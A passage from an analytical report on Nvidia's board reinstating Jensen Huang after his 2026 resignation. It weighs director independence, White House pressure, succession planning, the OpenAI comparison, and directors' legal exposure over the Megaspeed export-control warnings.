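However, long service does not explain the votes, because the board was unanimous both in accepting the resignation and in reversing that decision. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a director for four months, voted the same way as Coxe and Jones, who had served for 33 years. Unanimous votes can hide disagreements, but nothing in these two suggests that the newer directors were tougher on Huang.

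The directors' dependence on Huang for information may have mattered more than their friendships with him. Before November, Huang and Neal set the board's meeting agendas, and management prepared the material directors read, according to Lin. A director with no ties to Huang would still have known mostly what his managers chose to report. In an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Nvidia board faces governance questions, Yale fellow says* (2026), Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management pointed instead to the company's growth. He said Nvidia had grown from $40 billion to $4 trillion, and the board might be less prepared for the challenges that followed.

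Sonnenfeld called on the whole board to resign, and Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, said shareholders should demand a new one. A mass resignation now would disrupt the investigation, because the committee running it consists of independent directors. Huang would briefly be the only director, and the new members he helped choose would have to take over an unfinished investigation of him. Replacing the longest-serving directors in stages would be safer.

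### Government advice or political pressure

The directors said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had given them confidence in Huang's return. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called the episode "the mark of crony capitalism". Peter Cohan of Babson College told Huamani and Chan that the directors should have listened to Trump and then stuck to their decision to find a new chief executive.

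Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said the intervention fitted the Trump administration's habit of interfering directly in management decisions, according to The Business Times. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, calls the practice "Presidentialism" and thinks it is most visible when chief executives are close enough to Trump to insulate themselves from their boards.

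Fried points out that the government had already intervened once. He blames the original crisis on a leak from the administration, and thinks the leaker wanted to stop Nvidia's technology from reaching China. He argues that if the directors were entitled to worry about what anonymous officials had told the newspapers, they were also entitled to listen when the president and vice president contradicted those officials.

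That argument works for the narrow question of whether officials still considered Huang a security risk. But useful evidence would have come from the intelligence and law enforcement officials who knew the case, preferably in writing, and the board's lawyers would have tested it. Trump instead said he "felt very strongly" about Huang's return and had argued for it with the board. Outsiders don't know what else the directors heard, so they can't tell how much of the "input" was evidence.

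Directors can have a legitimate business reason to respond even to purely political pressure. The administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so directors who ignored a president's wishes might cost shareholders a great deal. Kinderman fears the case will encourage politicians to interfere more aggressively with other companies. If he is right, most of that harm will fall on people to whom Nvidia's directors owe no duty.

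Nvidia risks losing its political protection when Trump's term ends in January 2029, because a later administration could take a different view of the same exports. Trump also doesn't control state officials such as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips or confidential information went to China and whether the company misled investors. Bonta said Trump's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial federal enforcement.

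### Whether the board can still discipline Huang

Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked Bomey how the directors could restrain Huang in future if he got away with this. The directors still have every legal power they had on 11 November, but they have lost much of their ability to threaten Huang with dismissal, because he now knows what his absence did to the share price and who will call the board on his behalf.

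Fried expects the investigation to end in a pay cut and a reprimand, which he thinks would hold Huang accountable without seriously harming shareholders. Huang's shares are worth more than $140 billion, so a pay cut would hardly affect him. The directors could constrain him more by taking away some of his authority, for instance over customers he has personal ties to or over the people who check Nvidia's exports.

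A week after Huang's reinstatement, Nvidia said its new chief compliance officer would report to him and the board rather than to the nominating and governance committee, as originally planned. Nvidia did not explain the change. A new chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence and national security will also report to Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026).

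Adrian Balfour, who founded the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that it is normal for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. For him, the critical question is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. If Huang has those powers, the officer will be investigating the person who decides his or her future. The directors could settle this by publicly reserving those decisions for themselves.

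Nvidia criticised the "tone at the top" in its notice of 4 December, but it had to explain to the SEC why its quarterly report was late, so the admission was not entirely voluntary. The notice is therefore limited evidence that the board can still hold Huang to account. The investigators' final report will be a better test, especially if the directors publish its findings about him.

Elson also worried about Colette Kress, who had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his most aggressive financing plans before she became interim chief executive. "I'd leave if I were her," he told Bomey. She was still chief financial officer in early December, but if she left, the directors would lose the only person who had stood in for Huang, and their threat to replace him would be even weaker.

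### The missing successor

Some critics and defenders agree on this point more than their language suggests. Ford said the episode showed how hard it is for a board to hold its position when a company is built around one person. Kahl (2026) asked in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* how Nvidia had become so identified with its founder that the board seemed unable to offer investors a credible alternative. Both can accept Christian's view that the board had to act on 22 November and still blame the directors for having so few options.

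John Coffee, the Columbia professor, thought Huang had deliberately avoided creating a second-in-command. Mowshowitz (2026) went further in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, calling the outcome a victory for "deliberately setting things up to collapse without you". Neither has shown what Huang intended. But the board's responsibility doesn't depend on his motives, because the directors could have insisted on a deputy either way.

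Fried answers that Nvidia became the world's most valuable public company under this arrangement, and that good governance is only a means to such results. But Nvidia did not need a successor in those years, so its success does not show that it could safely do without one.

Apple's handover from Steve Jobs shows how preparing a successor can help. Tim Cook had run the company during Jobs's medical leaves, and when Jobs resigned in August 2011, Apple's shares fell by less than 1% the next day. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of succession planning, because investors had known for years that Jobs was ill and there was no scandal. A deputy at Nvidia would not have prevented the losses caused by the export and accounting inquiries, but with one in place the directors could have told investors on 12 November who would choose the next generation of chips.

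### The comparison with OpenAI

The closest precedent for a sudden reversal was at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" and agreed to take him back within five days.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal structure | A non-profit board controlled a for-profit company | A public company owned by its shareholders |
| Directors' main duty | To the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity | To the company and its shareholders |
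| Departure | Four of the six directors dismissed Altman | Huang resigned and the board accepted unanimously |
| Employees | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | About 8,800 self-described employees, out of more than 40,000, signed a public letter |
| Investors | Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board | Shareholders elect the directors and can sell at any time |
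| Directors afterwards | Three of the four who dismissed Altman left | All ten stayed |
| Investigation | Began after his return and ended in March 2024 | Began before the resignation and was unfinished in early December |

OpenAI's employees had more power than Nvidia's. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so OpenAI's directors could have lost almost all their staff within days. Nothing similar happened at Nvidia, where much of the visible support for Huang came from outsiders. For example, the heads of the Canadian companies Shopify and Cohere signed the open letter (Nichols, 2026, *Shopify, Cohere leaders join call for Jensen Huang to be reinstated*).

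Unlike OpenAI's directors, Nvidia's faced pressure from the stock market and the White House. OpenAI was private, so investors did not revalue it every day. Its directors also had more legal freedom to resist, because they could argue that the mission justified losing money, or even the company. Nvidia's directors had to take shareholders' losses seriously. Their decision to give in is therefore easier to defend legally, although OpenAI's directors were the ones who lost their seats.

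Sonnenfeld and his co-authors supported Altman's return but opposed Huang's, calling the circumstances "materially different". The accusation against Altman was vague, while Huang had admitted an affair and faced questions about export controls. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's firing and concluded that OpenAI's old board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

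Nvidia and OpenAI both reinstated their chief executives before anyone had finished investigating them. OpenAI kept Altman off its board until WilmerHale reported, but Nvidia's directors gave Huang his seat back on the first day. If they had waited as OpenAI did, Huang could still have run the company, as investors wanted, without having a vote on matters that concerned him.

Mowshowitz sees the OpenAI and Nvidia cases as examples of the same strategy, in which executives make themselves impossible to fire by threatening to destroy their companies. There is no public evidence that Huang made such a threat. But Nvidia's directors had three years to learn from OpenAI that dismissing a popular chief executive without a replacement can fail within days.

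### The reinstatement and the business judgment rule

A shareholder who sued over the decision to reinstate Huang would probably lose, because the business judgment rule is hard to overcome.

A conflict of interest would be hard to prove. Huang was not a director when the others voted, so he did not take part in the decision. Coxe and Stevens had billions of dollars at stake in the share price, but other shareholders gained in proportion to their holdings, and courts don't normally treat a shared gain as a conflict. A more promising argument comes from Fried's defence of the board. If the directors feared government action against themselves and brought Huang back to avoid it, they were protecting their own interests. A plaintiff would need evidence that this fear decided their votes.

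The information the directors relied on is easier to criticise. For example, they apparently did not consult Nvidia's senior executives. Even so, to hold them liable a court would have to find gross negligence, which means much more than an imperfect process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. Nvidia's board, by contrast, had been dealing with Huang's future for two weeks.

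A plaintiff would also struggle to show a loss, because the shares rose by almost a third when the board announced the decision. Most large Delaware companies have also adopted charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. Bomey wrote that the directors did the right thing, at least in the short term, if their only duty is to boost the share price. Their duty is broader, but the rule lets them decide how to weigh a quick recovery against slower damage to Nvidia's standards.

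### The duty of oversight and Megaspeed

The directors face more legal risk from claims about what they did before November. Tian compares Nvidia with two companies whose directors were sued over their duty of oversight. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against Blue Bell's directors, who had set up no way of monitoring food safety at the ice cream maker before a deadly listeria outbreak. In 2021, a lower court allowed claims against the directors of Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

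Nvidia differs from both because its nominating and governance committee had a written duty to oversee trade compliance, so a plaintiff could not easily argue that the board had no system for overseeing it. A plaintiff would have a better claim that the directors saw warnings and consciously ignored them.

| Date | Warning | What a plaintiff would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2025 | Federal investigators asked for records on Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it | Whether managers told the directors |
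| October 2025 | The New York Times and Senator Tom Cotton publicly raised concerns | Whether the directors asked for the findings of Nvidia's review |
| May 2026 | The research firm Culper alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Jensen and Alice Huang | Whether any director asked him about her |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times reported that US officials suspected her of helping Beijing | What the directors did in the ten days before they announced an investigation |

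Culper's report may be the most important of these warnings, because it concerned Huang's personal position as well as the customer. The directors had reason to be sceptical, since Culper is a short seller and profits when a company's shares fall. But they could easily have asked Huang about it. If they asked and he lied, a court would be unlikely to hold them liable. If nobody asked, the plaintiff's case is stronger, though a court might still see carelessness rather than bad faith.

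The size of Megaspeed's orders could also matter. According to George, shipment records seen by The Wall Street Journal link the company to almost $12 billion of chip orders for Chinese customers between early 2024 and mid-2025, about six times the purchases reported in 2025. Orders are not always delivered, and Megaspeed may not have bought everything directly from Nvidia. But if the figure is right, the directors would find it harder to argue that the customer was too small for them to notice.

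Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 helps the directors, because it suggests the company acted on a warning. It would help them much more if the committee's minutes showed they had known about it.

### Shareholder suits and investors' positions

By 10 November, shareholders had filed a proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang. Investors who sue a company for misleading them generally have to prove that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Huang's denial in May 2025 that anyone was diverting AI chips is an obvious candidate for such a statement. He could answer that he did not know about the evidence, and Nvidia could point to the many other reasons why its shares fell. Any settlement would come partly from Nvidia's own money, so current shareholders would be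 paying former ones.

Claims about the duty of oversight belong to the company, so a shareholder has to bring them on its behalf, in a derivative suit. Normally the board decides whether a company sues. To sue without its approval, the shareholder must show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for instance because they would probably be liable themselves. With Huang back, Nvidia has eleven directors, so the shareholder needs six. Huang counts as one, and Nora Johnson joined too recently to be responsible for most of the earlier warnings, so the shareholder needs five of the other nine.

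The Blue Bell case may also help. The court doubted that a director who owed his career to the family running the company could impartially decide whether to sue them. Pozner's argument about Nvidia's veterans is similar, but a director who already has $5 billion doesn't depend on Huang for a living. The plaintiff would do better to show that members of the old nominating and governance committee face a real risk of liability. Its five members were Neal, Jones, Stevens, John Dabiri and Melissa Lora, who together with Huang would make exactly six.

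Before filing such a suit, shareholders usually ask for company records. Delaware law lets them inspect board minutes and papers if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, although a 2025 amendment made it harder to obtain emails. Tian listed questions that Nvidia's minutes could answer, including who cleared Megaspeed, whether the reviewers reported to independent directors, and whether the board ever discussed Megaspeed. Minutes that didn't mention Megaspeed would hurt the directors, because courts may infer that the board never discussed it. Shareholders often request records privately, so the lack of a public request in early December is weak evidence that nobody had made one.

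Among investors, the clearest public criticism came from SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds. Its executive director argued in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job* (Patel, 2026) that investors can price in competition or rising costs but not a board that neglects its basic duties. Patel also wrote that the shares had soared on Huang's return although nothing about Nvidia's prospects had changed. That goes too far, since the company had a different chief executive and a public assurance from the president. Lindsey Stewart, of the research firm Morningstar, told Kahn that many investors would probably welcome Huang back but would still have questions about who was overseeing Nvidia's main risks.

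The funds that work with SOC hold more than $250 billion in total. BlackRock's stake in Nvidia alone is worth more than that. BlackRock and Vanguard hold many of their shares through index funds, which can't simply sell Nvidia in protest, so they can put pressure on the board mainly by voting. Neither firm has apparently taken a public position on the reinstatement. Nor have ISS and Glass Lewis, the two leading proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote. They may have to take a position by the 2027 annual meeting, when the directors are up for election. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters on 30 November that the board was not planning sweeping changes "at this time".
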